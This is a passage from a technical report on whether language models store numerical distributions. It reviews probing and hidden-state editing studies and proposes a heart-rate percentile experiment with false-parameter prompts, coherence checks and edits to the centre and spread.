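| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |

The edits moved the answers in a consistent direction, though not smoothly. The model's answer for Zittau's population rose 250-fold as the edit strength went from 0 to 0.1, then another 130-fold by 0.3. Heinzerling and Inui point out that 1.3 billion was once the population of China and 7.5 billion that of the world, so both figures are probably common in the training text. The edit seems to have given the later layers only the information that the number should be larger, and the model then produced a large number that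 was common in its training text.

The rank correlation between edit strength and population is still 0.98 in this example, because the jumps don't change the order of the answers. The researchers recorded the model's answers but not their probabilities. The probabilities might have shifted gradually, with the answer jumping whenever one familiar number became more likely than another.

Over the 100 test cases for each property, the correlation averaged 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation had by far the worst fit in the regressions, yet the edits controlled it better than they controlled longitude, which had a good fit. So a property's regression fit is a poor guide to how well an edit will control it. Part of the difference may come from using different measures, since a few badly predicted mountain towns can greatly lower R² without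 much affecting a rank correlation.

The edits also changed answers about other properties. Editing Llama 2 13B along the birth-year direction changed the death years it gave, with a correlation of 0.68. That is partly reasonable, because people born later tend to die later, but the side effects were widespread. The average correlation was 0.85 for the targeted property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53, so the intended effect was hardly larger than the side effects. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use a general scale from small to large, which it converts into years, metres or people depending on the question.

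This is good evidence that a model can represent the value of a fact in an ordered form and use it to answer, but it doesn't show that the model has stored a distribution. Popper has one birth year and Zittau has one population at a given time, so the experiment had no spread or shape to test. A model that had stored only the average resting heart rate, and nothing about how heart rates vary, might also change its answer from 65 to 75 beats per minute after an edit.

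### Whole distributions computed from the prompt

An experiment on random sequences comes closer to changing a whole distribution. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used hidden Markov models, which produce symbols from a process that an observer can't see. At each step, the process is in one of several states, each with its own probabilities of producing each symbol and of moving to the other states.

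An observer who knows these probabilities can calculate a belief, which is the probability of each state given the symbols so far. Suppose there are two equally likely states, A and B, and the symbol x appears 80% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B. After an x, the probability of A is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

The belief is then 73% A and 27% B. The observer updates it after every symbol and uses it to predict the next one. (A language model's "hidden state" is unrelated to the states of the process, despite the similar name.)

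Dai and colleagues gave 12 ordinary pretrained language models sequences from 75 such processes, without any further training. The models' predictions generally approached those of an observer who knew all the probabilities, although the models saw only the symbols. The researchers then examined the hidden states of Qwen3-1.7B for several quantities that it might be computing:

- **The ideal belief**, calculated from the true probabilities.
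- **A bigram prediction**, which uses only the latest symbol.
- **A soft n-gram prediction**, which learns how much weight to give each of the last few symbols.
- **A spectral belief**, which a different method estimates from counts of symbols that occur together.
- **The estimated parameters** behind the last two methods' predictions, which become more accurate as the sequence gets longer.

To test whether the model used a quantity present in its hidden states, the researchers first reduced those states to the few directions along which they varied most, usually eight, and trained a linear probe on them. They then took 1,024 pairs of sequences that implied different most likely states and made three kinds of patch. The broadest replaced the entire hidden state with the one from the other sequence. A narrower patch replaced only the components along the selected directions. The strictest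 made the smallest change that would shift the probe's output to the other sequence's value. A patch succeeded if the model's top prediction became the one implied by the other sequence's value.

In later layers, all three patches changed the predictions. In the first three layers, the result depended on the process. One process changed state slowly and produced noisy symbols, so good predictions required evidence from a long stretch of the sequence. For this process, the probe could already recover the belief accurately in the first three layers, but even replacing the entire hidden state there did not change the predictions. The later layers probably recomputed the belief from the earlier tokens, whose hidden states the patch had not changed.

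The bigram prediction is an even clearer case of information that the model does not always use. The probe recovered it easily in both of the main test processes. In the process where the latest symbol nearly identified the state, patching the bigram prediction worked almost as well as patching the ideal belief, but in the slow, noisy process it had essentially no effect. Patching the soft n-gram prediction was the most effective across the two processes. A probe could also recover the ideal belief from the hidden states of OLMo-2-1B, which did relatively badly at this task, but none of the patches changed its predictions.

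These results show that a pretrained model can represent a probability distribution over several possibilities and use it to make predictions. But the sequences were randomly generated, so the model's weights could not have contained the right belief for any of them, and the model had to compute it from the prompt, as it would a percentile from a supplied mean and SD. The states are also unordered categories with no mean or SD, and each patch changed the belief as a whole. The estimated parameters are closer to the distribution parameters in Paruchuri and colleagues' claim, but the main results on the estimated parameters come from probes rather than patches.

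### Edits to magnitude and frequency

Several studies from 2026 confirm that models use their representations of numerical size, although the numbers again come from the prompt. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) changed a model's answer about which of two numbers was larger by patching the directions that encoded the two numbers' values. It also traced much of the comparison to 12 neurons.

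Findings about older models may not apply to newer ones. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) changed the results of models' calculations by swapping parts of their hidden states. In Llama 3.1 8B, 11 directions that represent numbers as repeating waves produced 84% of the effect. In the newer Gemma4-12B, the 11 directions most like such waves produced 23%, so editing only those directions would miss most of what the model uses.

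*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) examines how models compare quantities with units. To compare 3 kilometres with 2,500 metres, a model could convert both to metres, or it could compare the numbers and units separately and combine the differences. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 3 is 2.92 below 2,500 and a kilometre is 3 above a metre, so 3 kilometres is longer by 0.08. Hidden-state edits based on these separate differences controlled a Qwen3 model's answers better than edits based on the converted lengths. A correct answer after a change of units therefore doesn't prove that the model has put both quantities on a common scale.

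The intervention closest to changing a stored frequency concerns grammar. English speakers can say either "gave her a book" or "gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favour each form. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) measured this preference, called verb bias, as the average share of probability that a model gave to the form with "to". They showed Llama 2 13B several sentences with the same verb and the same form, and saved the hidden state at the verb in the last one. Adding an average of such states to a new sentence with another verb made the model more likely to repeat the form.

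The strength of this effect depended on the first verb's bias. The researchers fitted a regression to find the direction that encoded bias, then made the smallest edit needed to set the bias to a chosen value. When they changed each verb's bias to its opposite, for example from 0.8 to 0.2, the relationship between bias and the effect reversed. When they gave every verb the same bias, the differences between verbs disappeared. The example sentences in each comparison all used the same form, so the original differences in bias must have come from the weights.

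The experiment therefore shows that a model can store a graded frequency and that changing it affects the output predictably. But the frequency is for a choice between two options, where the mean determines the standard deviation (SD). If 80% of outcomes count as 1 and the rest as 0, the mean is 0.8 and the SD is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Any edit that changes one also changes the other, unless it swaps the two options' frequencies, which changes only the mean. For heart rates or incomes, the mean doesn't determine the SD.

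Zhou and colleagues also edited a signal for how unexpected a sentence's form was, given its verb. The edits shifted the model's preferences as predicted. Without the edits, however, the saved states did not produce the larger effect that unexpected sentences should have. Editing a direction can therefore control the output even if the unedited state's effect doesn't depend on that direction in the same way.

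### Edits to uncertainty

Other researchers have changed how uncertain a model is about its next token. A common measure of this uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln(p), summed over all possible tokens

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found an orderly representation of entropy in the hidden states of Llama 3.1 70B, but moving the hidden state along it barely changed the actual entropy. A different representation tracked how surprising the latest token had been. Moving the hidden state towards greater surprise made the model less certain about the next token, and moving it towards less surprise made the model more certain. With only a probe, G. and Lindsey might have concluded that the model used the first representation to control its uncertainty.

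Neither edit tests the spread of a numerical distribution, because entropy ignores the distances between numbers. A model that splits its probability equally between 60 and 61 has an entropy of 0.69, and so does one that splits it equally between 40 and 90, although the SD is 0.5 in the first case and 25 in the second. *U-Space* (2026) similarly reduced a model's confidence in part of an answer by editing a direction associated with ambiguity, but this edit also changed uncertainty about text.

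No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the spread of a numerical distribution in a model while holding its centre fixed. Piskorz and colleagues recovered the centre and spread of a model's own next-number predictions, but they did not edit the hidden states to test whether the predictions would change accordingly.

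## An experiment that would separate the explanations

No one appears to have run an experiment that could tell all four explanations apart, so this section proposes one. Researchers have already used many of its parts for other purposes, and their results help predict what could go wrong. The first half needs only a model's answers, so it would work on any model, but the second half needs hidden states, which restricts it to open models.

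The example throughout is resting heart rate, with an illustrative normal distribution of mean 66 beats per minute and SD 8. A real study would calculate the percentiles from individual records and name the population in each prompt. It would also need a few dozen other quantities, because heart rate may be unusually easy for models. Paruchuri and colleagues report that added context did not help with heart rate, which they attribute to models already doing well on it.

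### Six versions of one question

The basic question is what percentile 74 beats per minute falls at. The prompt either names the quantity or calls it "a measurement", and it gives either no parameters, the true mean and SD, or a false mean of 76 with the true SD. With the true mean, z = (74 − 66) / 8 = 1, which is the 84th percentile. With the false mean, z = (74 − 76) / 8 = −0.25, which is the 40th.

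| Parameters in the prompt | Name present | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 if the model has stored the distribution | No correct answer |
| True (mean 66, SD 8) | 84 | 84 by calculation |
| False (mean 76, SD 8) | 40 to 84, depending on what the model trusts | 40 by calculation |

The versions without the name are a test of arithmetic. If a model answers 84 and 40 on those versions but something else when the name is included, the difference comes from what it associates with heart rates. The version with neither name nor parameters shows which numbers the model gives when it has to guess. A model might recognise heart rates from the numbers alone, so the researchers should also multiply every figure by an arbitrary factor such as 3.7, which leaves the percentile unchanged.

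Paruchuri and colleagues' idealized and context prompts may fill the row with true parameters, but their study didn't test false ones. The closest result on hiding the name is in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026). Bose tested whether a number in the prompt pulled gpt-oss-120B's estimates towards it. For well-known quantities the median anchoring index was 0, so the number typically had no effect. For invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the number. Bose points out that repeating it may be rational, because the prompt contained no other information. The experiment didn't include quantities that the model knew only roughly, which is probably how models know most subgroups.

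The size of the error in the false mean also matters. For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) recorded models' unaided answers, then showed the models documents in which the correct number had been multiplied by a factor between 0.1 and 10. In one example, GPT-4o put the maximum daily dose of a drug at 20 milligrams, when the correct figure was 30. It answered 45 when a document gave that figure, but 20 when the document said 300. Across all questions where a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%.

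A false mean of 150 beats per minute would be a poor choice because a model could reject it by knowing a single landmark, that resting hearts don't usually beat that fast. Rejecting a false mean of 76 takes more exact knowledge.

The wording should make clear how the model should use the parameters. "Assume a mean of 76" is an instruction, so a good model should answer 40 whatever it has learned about heart rates. "A website gives the mean as 76" allows the model to use a different mean. The study should use both wordings, because models don't always follow the instruction. In *Task Matters* (2025), models told to rely only on a passage still did worse when the passage contradicted their stored knowledge. An older benchmark, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), had models redefine π as 462 and give its first digit. In more than half of the model families, the largest version did no better than chance.

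### Measuring reliance on stored knowledge

If a model sees the name and the false mean and answers 65, it has followed neither source completely. Its position between them gives a measure of reliance on stored knowledge:

reliance = (z of answer − z from false parameters) / (z of unaided answer − z from false parameters)

Each answer is a percentile, and its z is the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a normal curve reaches that percentile. The table uses 84 as the model's hypothetical unaided answer.

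| Answer | z | Mean that would give this answer | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1.00 | 66 | 1.0 |
| 65 | 0.39 | 71 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 74 | 0.2 |
| 40 | −0.25 | 76 | 0.0 |

On the z scale, a model that behaves as if the mean were 71, halfway between the two sources' means, gets a reliance of 0.5 for any heart rate. On the percentile scale, its reliance depends on the heart rate. For 90 beats per minute, the true parameters give a percentile of 99.9 and the false ones give 96.0. A mean of 71 gives 99.1, which is about four fifths of the way from the false value to the true one.

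The formula uses the model's unaided answer because the model may have stored an incorrect figure. Suppose it has stored a mean of 70, so that its unaided answer is 69. If the false mean has no effect on the model, it will answer 69 again and its reliance will be 1. If the formula used the correct answer of 84 instead, its reliance would be only 0.6. High reliance therefore shows that a model uses its stored figure, and researchers have to check separately whether that figure is right.

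Each answer should go into the formula separately. A model that answers 84 half the time and 40 the other half averages 62, which would give a reliance of 0.44 even though no answer mixed the two sources. The models' answers in *ClashEval* mostly matched one source or the other. When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it gave an answer that matched neither only 6.5% of the time.

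*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Use the Scale They Are Given* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found more gradual behaviour. The researchers gave eight models a video and asked for a size or speed, with one real measurement in the prompt, such as the diameter of a ball. Multiplying all the supplied measurements by some factor should multiply the answer by the same factor. The researchers plotted the logarithm of the answer against the logarithm of the factor. A slope of 1 means the model follows the prompt, and a slope of 0 means it answers from its expectations about the objects.

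The median slopes ranged from 0.69 to 0.94. At a slope of 0.7, a tenfold change in the prompt changes the answer only fivefold. The models followed the prompt least on ordinary internet footage, with a median slope of 0.42, compared with 0.93 on clips without a background. Tan and colleagues suggest that expectations affect the answers more when objects are easy to recognise. Showing or hiding the name of a quantity should have a similar effect.

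The heart-rate study could calculate a slope too. It would supply several false means, such as 56, 61, 71 and 76, and plot the mean implied by each answer against the mean in the prompt. Reliance would be 1 minus the slope. Using false means on both sides of the true one would also cancel out a general tendency to give high or low percentiles. A regression could instead give the stored and supplied means separate weights, which would reveal a model whose answers depend on neither. *CogBench* (2024) does something similar for prior beliefs and new evidence in a puzzle about balls drawn from urns.

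The rest of the prompt must not contradict the false mean. For example, a prompt that gives the mean heart rate as 76 shouldn't also give the usual range as 50 to 82. When Tan and colleagues changed one measurement but not the camera distances, one model's median slope fell from 0.76 to 0.14.

Even an irrelevant 76 might move the answer. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, models read that a slot machine had stopped on 114 before they were asked what a pelican weighs. Irrelevant numbers like this clearly shifted a large reasoning model's answers to 5% of questions and a very small model's answers to 67.5%. Jhang provides a suitable control by presenting the same number either as the output of a random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable source. Only the difference between the two effects reflects the model's trust in the source. Qwen3-8B's anchoring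 index for random numbers was about 0.95, so a false mean would reveal almost nothing about that model's stored knowledge. The index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A false mean tests only the centre of the distribution. To test the spread, the prompt could give the true mean with a false SD of 16, which puts 58 and 74 beats at the 31st and 69th percentiles instead of the 16th and 84th. Two answers are enough to work out the SD that a model is using, if it treats the data as normal:

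implied SD = (74 − 58) / (z of answer for 74 − z of answer for 58)

Answers of 20 and 78 have z values of −0.84 and 0.77, so the implied SD is 16 / 1.61, or 9.9. That is about three quarters of the way from the false SD to the true one. A model might rely heavily on its own figure for the mean but hardly at all on its own figure for the SD, which would suggest that it had stored little about the distribution beyond its average.

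The whole experiment is feasible. With 30 quantities, 15 values of each, six versions and ten repeats, a model would answer 27,000 questions, fewer than the 32,184 calls in Jhang's study.

### Units, tails and unpublished subgroups

The remaining questions leave out the parameters because they test what the model has stored. Suppose it has stored only three figures, an average of 66 and limits of 50 and 82 that contain 95% of people. Estimating percentiles by drawing straight lines between these figures would put 74 beats at about the 74th percentile, ten points lower than the normal curve does. It would also put the same share of people, 3.0%, at every whole number from 66 to 82. On the normal curve, the share falls from 5.0% at 66 to 0.7% at 82. Asking about every whole number from 45 to 100 would show whether the answers follow a curve or a few straight lines.

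Percentiles are a poor way to ask about the tails, because a model that rounds to whole numbers can't distinguish 1 person in 100 from 1 in 1,000. A better question is how many people in 10,000 have a resting heart rate above 90. The illustrative normal curve gives 13, while the straight-line method gives none because its line reaches 100% at about 83 beats per minute. A real population may have a longer tail than the normal curve, in which case an answer that matched the real figure instead of 13 would be good evidence that the model had stored the distribution's shape.

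For the change of units, the prompt would give an average interval of 811 milliseconds between beats, equivalent to 74 beats per minute. A faster heart rate means a shorter interval, so the correct answer would be the 16th percentile instead of the 84th. A wrong answer would be hard to interpret on its own. When Tan and colleagues rewrote the measurement in a different unit, such as 10 millimetres instead of 1 centimetre, only 13% to 30% of answers stayed the same, and at least 40% changed by more than a factor of two. The heart-rate study should therefore also test whether the model can convert 811 milliseconds to beats per minute. If it can but still gets the percentile wrong, its knowledge probably applies only to the usual unit.

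Subgroups can come from random filters on a health survey, as in *OpenEstimate*, which selects them by how far they shift the average. A test of distributions needs a similar rule for the standard deviation. Otherwise, a model could pass by shifting the overall distribution without knowing the subgroup's spread. Some subgroups should also have a typical average but an unusual standard deviation.

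### Coherence checks

A model's answers can describe a distribution only if they are consistent with each other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) requires consistency before interpreting a model's probabilities as its beliefs, and tests for it both across separate conversations and within a single one. Separate conversations are the stricter test for heart rates, because a model that can see its earlier answers can adjust the next one to fit them.

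Three checks apply to percentiles:

- **Order.** The percentile of 75 beats must be at least as high as the percentile of 74.
- **Inversion.** If the model puts 74 beats at the 84th percentile, it should answer 74 when asked for the 84th percentile.
- **Combination.** The distributions of subgroups must add up to the distribution of the whole population.

The combination check is the hardest to pass by accident. Take two groups of equal size with means of 64 and 68, each with an SD of 8. The overall mean is 66. The overall variance, which is the square of the SD, is the average variance within the groups plus the variance between their means:

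overall SD = √(8² + 2²) = √68 = 8.25

The overall SD is larger than either group's because the groups have different centres. Percentiles are simpler to combine. The share of members at or below 74 beats is 89.4% in the first group and 77.3% in the second, so the overall share is their average, 83.4%. Averaging the shares this way works for distributions of any shape.

These groups are too similar for a sensitive test. A model that kept the SD at 8 would answer 84.1, less than one percentile point too high. If the groups had means of 56 and 76, the overall SD would be 12.8 and a value of 74 would be at the 69th percentile, but a model that kept the SD at 8 would still answer 84. The experiment should therefore include groups that differ a lot, such as endurance athletes and people who never exercise.

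Similar checks exist for surveys and probabilities. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) asks a model about subgroups defined by up to four characteristics (sex, race, education and religion), combines the answers using survey weights, and compares the result with the model's answer for the larger group. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues that compares direct estimates for a population with estimates built from its parts. The general rule behind this check is the law of total probability, and *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether frontier models obey it when they must infer the parts from evidence in the prompt.

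*Beyond Calibration* (2026) identifies two problems with such tests. First, random variation makes answers look less consistent than they are. If a model's answers to the same question vary with an SD of two points, its percentiles for 74 and 75 beats will appear in the wrong order about one time in six, even if they are correct on average. The researchers should measure this variation by repeating identical questions. Second, answers near 0 or 1 leave little room for inconsistency, so a confident or well-memorised set of answers looks more coherent. Near 90 beats, any model that always answers 99 or 100 will seem consistent.

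If a model failed these checks by more than random variation could explain, that would be strong evidence against a single stored distribution. Passing them would be weaker evidence for one, because answers interpolated linearly between landmarks would also pass the first two checks.

### Probes for centre and spread

In the internal half of the experiment, each prompt would name a quantity and a population but give no figures. The researchers would save the hidden state at the end of the name and train one probe to predict the mean and another to predict the spread. They would need several hundred quantities and would hold out whole domains, for example by training on finance and sport and testing on health. Otherwise, a probe could do well by learning that anything to do with heart rates has an SD of about 8.

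Spread tends to grow with the mean, which is a serious confound. The table uses figures for American Fitbit users and households from the report's earlier example calculations.

| Quantity | Mean | SD | SD divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting heart rate | 65.5 | 7.7 | 0.12 |
| Daily steps | 8,367 | 3,292 | 0.39 |
| Household income | $66,029 | $53,616 | 0.81 |

A probe could find only the mean and always set the SD to a third of it. For these three quantities, that rule accounts for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the SD, although it gives heart rate an SD of 22. A high score for predicting the SD would therefore be no evidence that a model had stored the spread.

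The probe should predict the SD divided by the mean instead. Piskorz and colleagues similarly divided the interquartile range by the median when they recovered the spread of a model's own predictions. The ratio makes sense only for quantities with a true zero. For example, the temperatures in Paruchuri and colleagues' example prompt have a ratio of 1.19 in Celsius but 0.44 in Fahrenheit. For quantities without a true zero, researchers could compare populations with nearly equal means and different SDs, and test whether the probe identifies the more varied one.

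A third probe could test for the distribution's shape, measured for example as the distance from the median to the 90th percentile divided by the distance from the 10th percentile to the median. This ratio is 1 for any normal distribution and about 1.57 for any Gumbel distribution. All three probes should also outperform probes on static word vectors, which may encode that amounts of money vary more than body measurements do.

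### Changing the centre and spread separately

If the probes succeed, the next step is to edit the hidden state along the directions they found and ask the model for percentiles again. The cumulative distribution function determines how the answers should change. The table shows the correct percentiles before any edit, after an edit that raises the mean from 66 to 70, and after one that raises the SD from 8 to 12.

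| Beats per minute | No edit | Mean raised to 70 | SD raised to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 16 | 7 | 25 |
| 66 | 50 | 31 | 50 |
| 74 | 84 | 69 | 75 |
| 82 | 98 | 93 | 91 |

Nobody knows in advance how strong an edit must be to raise the mean by four beats, so the researchers could adjust the strength until the answer for 74 beats falls from 84 to 69, then check the other three values without further adjustment.

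Raising the stored mean should lower the percentile given for any heart rate, because that rate would be lower relative to the mean. It should also raise the answers to quantile questions. An edit along a general direction for larger numbers, which Heinzerling and Inui suspect they found in one of their models, would probably raise both kinds of answer. The percentile answers would therefore help distinguish a stored mean from a general direction.

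The edit to the spread needs a similar check, because an edit that only made the model's answers more moderate would also move percentiles towards 50. Quantile answers can distinguish the two. Raising the SD to 12 moves the 84th percentile from 74 to 78 beats and the 16th from 58 to 54, so the model's quantile answers should move away from the centre. An edit that only moderated the answers would leave them unchanged or move them towards the centre.

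The experiment would repeat both edits on prompts that hide the name and supply the parameters. If the answers change on those prompts too, the edit may be interfering with the arithmetic rather than with stored knowledge. The experiment would also compare both edits with random edits of the same size.

Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether an edit changes different properties by the same amount or in proportion to their usual size. A proportional edit that raised the mean from 66 to 70 would also raise the SD from 8 to 8.5. Then 58 beats would fall at the 8th percentile, compared with the 7th if the SD had not changed. That difference is too small to detect reliably, so researchers could find good evidence that a model stores a centre without being able to show that its centre and spread are fully separate.

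### Predictions and ambiguous results

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it alone is true. The entries for landmark figures assume the three figures above. Supplied-parameter calculation makes no prediction when the prompt has no parameters, so its entries for those prompts describe a model that has to guess.

| Test | Stored distribution | Landmark figures | Supplied-parameter calculation | Surface pattern matching |
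|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 beats, name only | 84 | About 74 | A guess, perhaps 50 | A plausible round number |
| 74 beats, name hidden, true parameters | 84 if it can also calculate | 84 if it can also calculate | 84 | Somewhat above 50 |
| 74 beats, named, false mean of 76 | 40 to 84 | 40 to 84, or its own landmark answer | 40 | Slightly below 50 |
| 811 milliseconds, name only | 16 if it can convert | About 26 if it can convert | A guess | Often the wrong end of the scale |
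| People per 10,000 above 90 beats | Close to the real figure | None, or a remembered figure | A guess | A small round number |
| Unpublished subgroups | Correct centre and spread, if stored | Overall figures, perhaps shifted | A guess | Stereotypes |
| Coherence without parameters | Passes all three checks | Passes order and inversion, may fail combination | No reason to pass | Fails often |
| Probe for relative spread, new domains | Succeeds | Succeeds only where it has stored a range | Fails | No better than word vectors |
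| Separate edits to centre and spread | All percentiles move as the curve requires | Changes mainly near the edited landmark | No consistent effect without parameters | Answers rise or fall together |

A real model will probably use several of these processes. It might store the distribution of heart rates, store only a few reference points for incomes, and produce a rough estimate for water bills. So the researchers should analyse each quantity separately before averaging across quantities.

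A model that follows the false mean could still know the true one. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o often adopted a wrong figure from the prompt after giving the right one unaided. A model could also resist the false mean if it had stored only an average of 66 and nothing else about the distribution. So only the versions of the prompt that give no parameters can establish what a model has stored.

A model that stores only a mean and a standard deviation, and calculates from them, would pass most tests on ordinary values. Asking the questions with and without written reasoning would show how much the model depends on that calculation, but the stored information could be the same in both cases. Skewed quantities would be more informative, because a normal curve fits their tails poorly.

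A model could store a distribution for the whole population and still fail on unpublished subgroups. A model might also succeed on them by combining general facts about age, fitness and medication. The combination check could still show that the estimates are consistent with each other.

A model that remembered all 99 percentiles of heart rate separately would be the hardest case to settle from answers alone. Editing its hidden state might distinguish it from a model that stored a curve, if changing one percentile left the others the same. But a failed edit would prove little, because the model might retrieve the figures at a layer or token that the researchers hadn't changed.
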